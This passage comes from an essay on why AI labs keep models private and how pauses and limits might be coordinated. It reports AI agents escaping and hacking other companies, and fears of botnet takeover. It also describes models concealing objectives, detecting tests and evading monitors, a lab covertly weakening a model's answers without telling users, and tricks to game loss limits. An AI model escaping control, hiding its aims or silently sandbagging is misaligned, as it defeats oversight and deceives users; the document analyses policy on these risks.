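OpenAI halted training twice with no sign that it was ahead, so a frightening incident can be enough to make a lab stop for a few weeks, even without an obvious lead. This is mildly encouraging about pauses in general, but it doesn't support the idea that a lab must first build a lead by withholding its models.

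Anthropic's November delay fits the hopeful argument best, because the company was in a strong position and slowed down without an emergency. But Amodei didn't describe the delay as using the company's lead, and Anthropic hasn't said that the conditions in Appendix A applied. The company might have delayed even with a smaller lead or none.

Six weeks is also shorter than the two to nine months that Greenblatt's Plan C assumes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan after the summer pauses that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The ad hoc decisions so far show that both companies will give up some weeks of training for safety, but not whether either would give up several months just because it had a large enough lead.

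## How a private lead affects a pause that others must join

A lab can pause on its own judgement, but for several labs to pause together, someone has to convince the others that the danger is real, offer them terms they can accept and show that nobody is cheating. A lead based on unreleased models affects all three tasks, in some ways helping a joint pause and in others hindering it.

### What a joint pause needs

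In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says a society needs better safety methods, good judgement of the risks, and restraint, which is the ability to hold back AI capabilities when safety requires it. Labs will struggle to agree on restraint if they judge the risks differently. If only the leader has the model with the most worrying test results, its rivals must either see the tests or trust a competitor that would gain if they slowed down.

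A lead also makes it harder to agree on the terms of a pause. Suppose lab A is six months ahead of lab B, and both agree to pause for a year. If both stop development immediately, A will still be six months ahead when they restart. If they instead cap capabilities at A's present level, B can continue for six months and catch up. A would naturally prefer that both stop immediately, while B would prefer the cap.

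A secret model makes either deal worse. If four months of A's six-month lead come from a model B doesn't know about, B will think a freeze leaves it two months behind when it actually leaves it six. If the labs set a common limit at the level of A's products, A will already be over the limit when it signs. It can then either reveal its lead or deceive B about its compliance.

Inspectors would also struggle, because they won't ask about a model they don't know exists, even though they can count the chips in a known data centre and ask how they are used. Lab A could stop all its training, pass every inspection of its training clusters and still use the private model to design a successor, which it could build when the pause ends.

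### What a leader can offer

A lead lets a lab slow down first and see whether the others follow. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of a moderately dangerous race, doing so benefited the leader only if its lead was fairly small and it could trust its rival to slow down too.

If all the American labs stopped together, their lead over China would be the one that mattered. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, puts this lead at about 4 to 8 months. But the group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs halted, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The American labs could spend part of that year on safety, watch what China did and speed up again if it came too close. Keeping models from distillers does the most to preserve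 a lead when all the American labs pause together.

The leader may also meet new dangers first and warn everyone else. Amodei says he wrote his September essay partly because OpenAI's agents had escaped in July. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. But outsiders were bound to learn about the July escape, because the agents had hacked other companies. If the agents had misbehaved only on OpenAI's own computers, outsiders would have had to rely on OpenAI to tell them.

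A leader has to give up some secrecy to warn others convincingly. In November, OpenAI published figures on how well its successive models predict text before any further training. Cotra and Denain (2026) used these in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This showed outsiders, including OpenAI's competitors, how quickly frontier models were improving. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publication gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage.

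Finally, people listen to a leader. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Amodei tries to influence other companies partly through hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this still works to some extent for a lab that is behind. Mowshowitz argues from this concession that if a lab can raise standards from second place, it has a weaker excuse for speeding up the whole field to be first.

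### What secrecy costs

Officials and voters judge AI largely by the products they can try. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) writes that Congress was divided and inactive in September, and unlikely to pass major safety legislation before a serious incident. If politicians act only after they see something alarming, a lab that keeps its most alarming model private may delay the law it says it wants.

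A lab can show what a dangerous model can do without releasing it, by publishing test results or letting officials examine the model in private. But the gap between what exists and what the public can see may soon widen, because Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, according to Parekh. The company had good reason to do this, but people will be debating a slowdown on the basis of older models as a result.

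Rivals may also suspect that a slowdown is a trick to keep them behind. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei, in his September essay, asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and to stop smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. Amodei wrote that such measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", but also that global pacing would need China's cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called this contradictory in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

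China's official responses were just as hostile. An editorial in the state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's warning as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). When American officials rejected the slowdown, Global Times quoted experts who said that both American camps wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

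China would object to chip controls whatever the labs kept private, and a state newspaper isn't a neutral source, so the episode is better evidence about open attempts to stay ahead than about secret models. It does show how hard it is to please two governments at once, because Amodei needed the chip controls to reassure Washington that America wouldn't lose its lead in a slowdown, and the same controls gave Beijing its reason to refuse.

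Some people who work for the labs that are behind also don't want a pause to freeze the ranking. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a blog post that he expects AI to match his own programming within a year and mourns the loss. He keeps working because other companies would build the same models without him. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he also doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI openly and cheaply, and especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. Liu is one engineer writing for himself, but a private American lead confirms his suspicion that these companies won't share their best AI, and he would have to accept that lead under a pause that preserved it.

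### Which proposals restrict internal models

A pause that covers only released products would let the leading lab keep developing models in private, so it matters whether a proposed pause also covers models that stay inside the lab.

In June 2026, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of a pause that developers could verify, but left the terms to later negotiation. A verified stop to training would cover private models still in training. The terms would determine whether labs could keep using private models they had already finished.

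Amodei's September essay is more specific. It has three steps, which labs and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier lab gives an outside team the kind of access an employee has, so that the team can check safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares this to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
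2. Democratic coordination. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate in this way.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators matter most for hidden models, because a lab would find it much harder to conceal a model from people who work in its offices. They don't restrict anything by themselves; that would depend on the limits in the later steps, which the essay outlines without giving numbers.

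His November essay turns the plan into an outline for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. As Parekh summarises it, a lab would have to assess the risks whenever it began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government testers or licensed outsiders could block internal training as well as releases. Capability thresholds would stop a lab from training or deploying a stronger model unless its safety and security had improved to match. The law would also require Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new model to help build the next one.

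This law would restrict private models directly. Anthropic's 14-day wait is much weaker, and safety and security staff may use the new model from the first day. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to 85 when it should stop the car. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and extreme capabilities. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, and the delay would be shorter if researchers used the time to prepare experiments for the new model.

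#### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki's proposal relies on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. The model reads a text it hasn't seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N]

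Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token. A model that predicts better has a lower loss. OpenAI calls the same quantity log-perplexity.

The common limit would be a loss that no lab may go below until researchers reach an agreed milestone. That milestone could be a replacement for today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects powerful new abilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models in that range to be harder to audit and better at noticing when they are being tested, according to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

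A loss limit would apply to a new model whether or not the lab planned to release it. It wouldn't restrict further training of existing models or their use in research, so a lab with a strong private model could keep training it and using it for research.

Labs would first have to make their loss figures comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, the average is 1.0 for a model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and 0.77 for one that splits it into 1,300. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would largely solve this.

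Kaplan welcomed the proposal for Anthropic but had three objections, which 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Loss misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A loss limit would therefore stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
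2. A lab could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong, at almost no cost.
3. Labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also cites Anthropic's reply that labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Kaplan wants labs to track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last measure would be especially useful for detecting a private lead.

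Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a lab could cheat on such a limit. A model trained never to produce the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give that letter a probability of zero. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss a subtler one. The three also worry that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They still support the limit, because it would slow progress somewhat and labs could tighten the standard later. The problem with reinforcement learning is more serious for a private leader than for the field as a whole, since the leader probably has the best pretrained model to start from.

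#### Rules about computing power and internal use

The AI Futures Project offers four options for the US government. The simplest is a temporary pause. The government could enforce it by letting labs use their computing power only to serve outside customers, and any chips that customers didn't need would stand idle. Labs would keep their revenue but couldn't train frontier models. They might still generate training data in advance, and their staff could look for ways to run models more cheaply.

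A longer-lasting option would make labs use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. Auditors inside the companies would check the split and watch for customers who are really helping the lab, for example by using its model to generate training data and selling it back. The group would therefore ban labs from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

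The rule would make labs publish the code and results from the safety share, with some exceptions, to stop them from passing off capability research as safety work. A lab that used the safety share for capability research would be paying for discoveries that its competitors got free. But labs might avoid testing their newest methods for safety, since they would have to publish them. The group suggests starting with a safety share of 5%, small enough that labs would do little harm if they misused all of it.

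This rule still lets a lab give customers an older model and keep its newest for the 5%. But keeping a model private helps the lab less when it has so little compute to run the experiments the model proposes.

A third option, aimed more directly at private models, would let labs use a model for AI research only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier. Labs could sell the model during those nine months, so the public would probably get each model before the lab's own researchers could use it to build the next. This would reverse the present order, in which labs use models internally before selling them. It would also give the public time to see what a model can do before it speeds up research. Auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research.

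The last option is to cap each company's risk, as judged by outside assessors who work inside the labs. The group's example is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. The group thinks a cap this high may be realistic because a full-speed race might carry a 75% risk. A cap would cover a private model for as long as using it was dangerous, but it depends heavily on the assessors' competence.

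| Measure | What it restricts | Effect on a model the lab keeps private |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly | Outsiders learn that it exists |
| Testers with power to block | Training and release | They can stop its training |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Use of new models to improve the next | The lab can't use it for capability research at first |
| Limit on pretraining loss | New pretrained models | Stops a new one below the limit, but not more reinforcement learning on an old one |
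| Minimum compute for customers and safety | Compute for capability research | The lab may use it, with few chips for experiments |
| Nine-month age rule | Use of recent models in AI research | The lab can't use it for AI research until it is nine months old |
| Cap on monthly risk | Whatever makes the company too dangerous | The lab may have to stop using it |

### Whether one lab's pause would move governments

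A leader could try to start a joint pause by stopping alone. Many officials conclude that lab executives' warnings about AI aren't serious because the executives keep building it as fast as they can. A lab that lost money by stopping would send what economists call a costly signal, an action that reveals a motive because an actor without that motive wouldn't pay for it. Officials might then believe the warnings and pass a law that bound every lab.

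The usual objection to a lab pausing alone, that a less careful lab would overtake it, applies only if the pause outlasts the lead. According to Parekh, Amodei notes that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, but Congress could easily spend longer than that on a bill. The lab could still start the debate and resume work before it lost first place, but it would then have to explain why the danger no longer justified stopping.

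A large lead also makes a pause weaker evidence of a lab's sincerity, because a lab that is a year ahead gives up little by stopping for three months. If the lead consists of unreleased models, officials can't tell how much the lab is giving up. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its six-week delay in November, so the announcement probably didn't persuade sceptics that the delay was expensive.

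There is little evidence so far. OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped some training by early September, but when reporters asked President Trump about a slowdown on 13 September, he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Since then the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. The summer's pauses may have contributed to these measures, but so may the hacking incidents that caused the pauses, the employees' letter and Amodei's first essay. Anthropic's November delay came too late to affect either measure.

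### Governments can also take a lead away

The American government objects to a slowdown mainly because of China. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump told reporters in Ireland, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for some guardrails but said losing America's edge would threaten national security. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that European governments also ruled out halting AI.

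The objection is strong against a long American pause that China doesn't join, but much weaker against a short one if AI Futures Project is right that China would need about a year to catch up. Amodei himself estimates that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, which would still leave room for a pause of a few months. Racing also may not protect the lead. AI Futures Project points out that American labs can't yet defend themselves against a determined state, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after an American lab built it. A lab that slowed down and improved its security could end up with a longer lead.

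A government that believes the winner takes everything might not let a leading lab stop, however good these arguments are. The hopeful case for withholding depends on the lab deciding how to use its lead. But the further ahead a lab gets, the more its model looks like a national asset. Officials could demand access for the military, make the lab share its methods with other American companies or press it to keep training. The US government has already issued an export directive on Anthropic's models. It also has broad powers under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. AI Futures Project lists the act as one possible way to control the supply of compute.

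The same powers could help bring about a pause. A government could order every American lab to stop, which no lab can do, and so remove the leader's fear that its domestic rivals would pass it. The plan of a lab that builds a lead in order to pause therefore depends on what the government does when it learns of the lead. Secrecy delays that discovery, but it also means that officials may first hear about the model from a leak or an accident, before the lab has had a chance to make the case for stopping.

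### One company with the strongest systems

Even if the government leaves the leader alone and the leader keeps its promise to pause, one company would still have a more powerful AI system than anyone else. It would keep that advantage throughout the pause, because a pause in training would stop anyone from catching up. Meanwhile, it could use the system to find weaknesses in other people's software, plan its business or draft the rules it wants governments to adopt.

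Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the leading AI company should decide how fast the whole industry moves. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and concludes that governments should regulate the companies instead of trusting them to regulate themselves. This criticism applies even if Amodei is sincere, because an honest executive with sole control of the strongest AI can still make a bad decision, and the company's future leaders may be less honest.

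If governments have the power to set the pace of AI development, some of the danger comes from them instead. AI Futures Project warns that a hostile government could use risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, because the assessments depend on the assessors' judgement. A rule about how labs divide their compute would apply equally to all labs, and officials would find it harder to misuse without being noticed.

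The group has recommended making all AI research public for an international pause. Nobody could then build a secret lead, and each country could see what the others were doing. The group is less keen on this if the United States pauses alone, since China would get the research without giving anything in return. Liu's preferred remedy is to supply the best AI cheaply and openly to everyone. If that meant publishing the models' weights, no single company would hold the strongest system, but no one could withdraw a dangerous model once thousands of people had copied it.

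## Possible motives for restricting access

Seven motives for restricting access to a model are plausible, and a lab may have several at once. They differ in what the lab gains, what it gives up and what it would do next.

### Preventing misuse

A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. If a lab gives the model to defenders first, they have some time to repair their systems before attackers get a comparable tool. The lab also lowers its risk of being blamed for a disaster. OpenAI followed this pattern in early September, when it said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

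The lab loses sales and goodwill by restricting access. Many users complained that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 blocked too much. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect attempts to get round the safeguards, although it had promised some business customers to keep none, as Ben Thompson points out in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions the data rule among the problems behind a disappointing third quarter, in which Anthropic's revenue grew 45%.

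A lab worried mainly about misuse has no reason to stop training or to keep the model from its own researchers. It would work on filters and monitoring, and widen access as these improved. It would also have less reason to restrict access once a rival released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because attackers could use that one.

### Fear of the model itself

A misaligned model can do harm without a malicious user. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports on the prospectus Anthropic published in October, before its initial public offering. In it, Anthropic warns that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of its successors. The company adds that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that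 its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

A prospectus is weak evidence of what executives fear, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from investor lawsuits. The list of risks in Anthropic's prospectus is about 94 pages long. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger and treats most alignment problems as routine.

If a lab's main motive were fear of the model itself, it would restrict its own staff as well as its customers. A few researchers might study the model on isolated computers while everyone else went back to an older model. The lab would retrain the model or discard it, and it wouldn't use the same methods to train a stronger successor until it understood what had gone wrong. It would therefore have to give up the faster research that a private model makes possible, whereas a lab with other motives could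 keep it. OpenAI's halt in late September fits this description because it covered internal use of the newest models with tools. A lab that keeps a model from the public while its researchers use it at full speed either isn't very afraid of it or has decided to take the risk.

A lab that restricts access because it thinks a model is unsafe should keep its restrictions even when a rival catches up, since the rival's progress wouldn't make the model any safer.

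### National security, by choice and by order

A lab may also want to keep a model from a hostile state. It would then offer access to its own government and to trusted organisations at home and in allied countries, spend heavily on security, and continue training to keep its country ahead. It would lose foreign customers. But sometimes a government requests or orders the restriction, in which case it is evidence of the government's motives and may not be evidence of the lab's.

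Anthropic received such an order on 12 June 2026, an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Thompson writes that the report apparently came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a major supplier of the computing power that runs its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws in it. The company said this had turned up only minor problems, which other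 public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process for doing so.

In late June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

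Anthropic was trying to sell its best models when they disappeared in June. Bove reports, citing Politico, that the company had resisted requests from the administration to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Someone who noticed only the disappearance might have attributed it to the company's caution. The order also locked out some of Anthropic's own staff, so unlike most withholding, it could reduce the company's lead by slowing its research while its rivals carried on.

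OpenAI faced a milder restriction the same month, when the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. It complied and delayed the public launch, though Altman said the company didn't consider the process quite optimal. Other cases may not be public. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realise, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He doesn't name them or explain why officials keep this quiet.

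#### The pause in cryptography research

In July, Anthropic was still publishing its discoveries about encryption. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, working independently with unreleased models, had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the encryption that internet users rely on. Both companies told the government. According to VandeHei, the labs hadn't broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

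VandeHei found it unclear whether all the labs complied, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Reuters report carried in Geo News, 2026). One source said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said that Google's had practically stopped in November.

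In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models wouldn't help anyone develop new attacks. The statement mentions close consultation with the government about disclosure, but no request to stop. It also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

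The companies' restraint seems to have been only partly voluntary. They apparently agreed that the findings should stay secret, and might have kept them secret without being asked, but their use of Goldwasser's argument suggests that they would have preferred to continue the research. Altman sounded more content with the arrangement on a podcast the day after the statement. He said that the government was right to decide who sees what, and called encryption something of a special case.

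This episode is also relevant to coordinated pauses, because three direct competitors stopped the same line of research within a few months without a treaty or a new law. Because the NSA approached all of them, each had less reason to fear that an American rival would carry on. But the pause covered only one field, and the labs kept training general models.

Even this narrow pause has critics. One of Reuters' sources said it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. But a two-month delay in one branch of mathematics doesn't shorten a lab's overall lead by two months. The security expert Christopher Soghoian made the more basic objection that foreign companies would do the research anyway, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

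The NSA is considering stricter rules that might require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first. If such rules became compulsory, a lab's silence about cryptography would no longer be evidence of its own caution.

### Profit

A lab can make money from a restricted model by charging a few large customers a high price for something their competitors can't buy. Restricting access also saves the expense of supporting millions of users and makes the model harder to copy.

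Copying seriously threatens the labs' business. In Stratechery, Thompson describes the pessimistic case for investors, in which OpenAI and Anthropic have together lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models, which developers, mostly Chinese, then distil into free alternatives. If those alternatives become good enough, the labs may never recover their costs. Thompson expects Anthropic to respond by putting its models into its own products for particular kinds of work while restricting the API, through which other companies build on them. He also expects it to give safety as the reason.

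Restricting access to a model just to prevent copying can earn a lab less than selling it to everyone. In an invented example, a lab could sell a model to everyone for $1 billion a month until copies appear after six months and cut its sales to $300 million a month. Or it could sell only to large customers for $600 million a month and prevent copying entirely. The general release earns more in total for the first 14 months, and by then the lab will probably have a better model to sell. If copies appear after only three months, the restricted release earns more in total after seven months. Restriction is therefore more profitable only if the lab expects very fast copying or large customers who will pay very high prices.

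Restricting a model can also advertise the company's other products, since people are curious about something too powerful to sell. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics call this "doom marketing". This marketing works best shortly before the company sells something else, such as a weaker version of the model or shares in the company.

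A lab that restricted a model for profit would keep training and use its computing power for whatever earned the most money. It would choose customers by what they could pay rather than by how they would use the model. Once a rival offered something similar, the lab could no longer charge extra for exclusive access, so it would cut the price and sell to everyone.

### The share listing and the charge of self-interest

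On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which called for the option of a coordinated slowdown. It had filed confidentially for a share listing only days earlier, and commentators quickly noticed the timing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that some observers wondered whether the company was stirring up hype. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also pointed out the timing. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* (2026) criticised both companies for launching new models and offering free usage while warning about the speed of development. Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who wrote that the big companies were all jumping on a "hype train".

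The company had a lot of money at stake. Its $81.3 billion share sale broke the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*, 2026). Publicity that raised the offer price by 1% would have been worth about $800 million. The shares sold for $83 and opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

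The timing is still weak evidence, because Anthropic has warned about AI for years and one of its warnings was likely to come out near the filing whatever its motive. The prospectus is a better test, because a company that used danger to attract investors would emphasize it there. Nolan found it unusual that the document mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" at all. But Mowshowitz observes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic expected the danger to deter investors, which doesn't fit the idea of doom marketing. It would fit a subtler kind of self-interest, in which a company stresses the danger to lawmakers but plays it down to shareholders.

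David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of having a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it wants rules that would slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects this description.

Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public. He also argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, because the government would make other labs adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. He expects Anthropic to revise the proposals if they get in its way.

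Rules like these would burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, but a sincere company would propose them too, because it would adopt the practices it thought necessary before asking others to do the same. Amodei's later proposal that labs wait before using a new model in their research is harder to explain as favouritism, since Anthropic had committed itself to a much shorter wait than the one he proposed. A delay that applied equally to every lab would still leave the leading lab ahead.

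Anthropic didn't reply when Scientific American asked about criticism that it overstates what its systems can do. But it has defended its February decision to drop its promise to pause on its own. Kaplan said at the time that stopping while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Nolan, and the company denied that it was giving in to market pressure.

Thompson thinks Anthropic's people sincerely believe their safety reasons, and that those reasons keep turning out to be good for business. He compares the company to Apple, which presents self-serving decisions as good for its users and is often right. If so, a lab's sincerity is a poor guide to its behaviour, because a sincere lab and a cynical one would make the same choices until safety and profit clearly conflicted.

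### Too little computing power

The strongest models are usually expensive to run. If a new model uses five times as much computing power per answer as the old one, the lab needs five times as many chips to move all its customers over. If it lacks the chips, it can keep most customers on the old model and sell the new one to a few, which gives up some revenue from the new model but keeps the service running.

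Thompson writes that the industry doesn't have enough computing power to meet demand, which makes this motive plausible for any lab. But labs still give their subscribers large allowances. He cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 subscription buys $8,000 worth of Claude use, or $14,000 worth of OpenAI's Codex. A lab that was very short of chips could cut these allowances before withholding a model. Thompson thinks the labs keep them partly because records of real use help them train better models. Withholding the best model would also mean losing some of those records.

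A chip shortage should also be temporary. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power and will need more. It has $131 billion on hand, so it will have to sell a lot of AI to pay for the rest. A lab that had restricted its model only because it lacked chips would open it to more customers as the chips arrived.

In the meantime, the lab would ration the model through high prices, usage limits or a waiting list. It wouldn't need to ask customers about their occupation or country. If a rival caught up, the lab would have to move some chips from research to customers or lose sales.

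### A lead to spend and a lead to keep

A lab that wants a lead restricts access to its best model so that rivals can't copy the model or use it in their own research. As a result, the lab gives up sales and learns less from users. Whether the lab wants the lead for safety or for dominance, its next step is to use the model to build a better one.

The launch of Fable 5 was an unusually clear case of a lab trying to prevent rivals from using its model this way. Anthropic limited how much Fable would help with developing frontier language models, for example with systems for training them. It made Fable less effective at this work without telling the user, whereas on other sensitive topics Fable openly passed the question to a weaker model. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The hidden limits were controversial, and Anthropic replaced them by openly passing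 these requests to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's published reason was to avoid speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. A lab saving its lead for a pause would give this reason sincerely, but one that wanted to dominate the market would impose the same limits and could give the same reason. Thompson takes the episode as a sign that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build frontier models, and concludes that its leaders effectively want power over everyone. A limit on helping competitors is weak evidence for this, because most companies would like to have one whatever they think about safety.

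The prospectus somewhat supports the less hopeful reading. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop" (recursive self-improvement), and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also reads the document as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but will slow down further only if the whole industry does. A company that expected to stop alone for several months would have good reason to warn its shareholders.

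Anthropic's policy commits it to delaying development if it is clearly ahead and can't show that its model is safe. Shareholders may be unable to prevent such a delay. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep largely controlling the company through a special class of shares, which would let them order a pause that other investors opposed, or keep the lead when others wanted them to stop. The decision would then depend on the motives of very few people.

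A lab's leaders may want to keep a lead because they sincerely believe that powerful AI is safest in their hands. Such a lab could be as reluctant to pause development as one that only wanted money.

### What each motive would lead a lab to do

The table describes a lab with one main motive. A real lab with several would behave less neatly.

| Main motive | Who gets access | Price | Does training continue? | Where compute goes | When a rival catches up |
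|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Vetted defenders, then everyone | Normal, or low for defenders | Yes | Much as before, with more for filters and monitoring | Releases the model if the rival has released an equally dangerous one |
| Fear of the model | A few safety researchers | Not for sale | Only to find and fix the problem | Alignment tests and retraining | Keeps the restrictions |
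| National security, by the lab's choice | Its own government and trusted allies | Less important than who the buyer is | Yes | Defence, security and capability research | Speeds up, especially if the rival is foreign |
| National security, by government order | Whoever the government allows | Whatever the lab would normally charge | Yes, unless the order forbids it | Wherever the lab would have put it anyway | Presses the government to lift the order |
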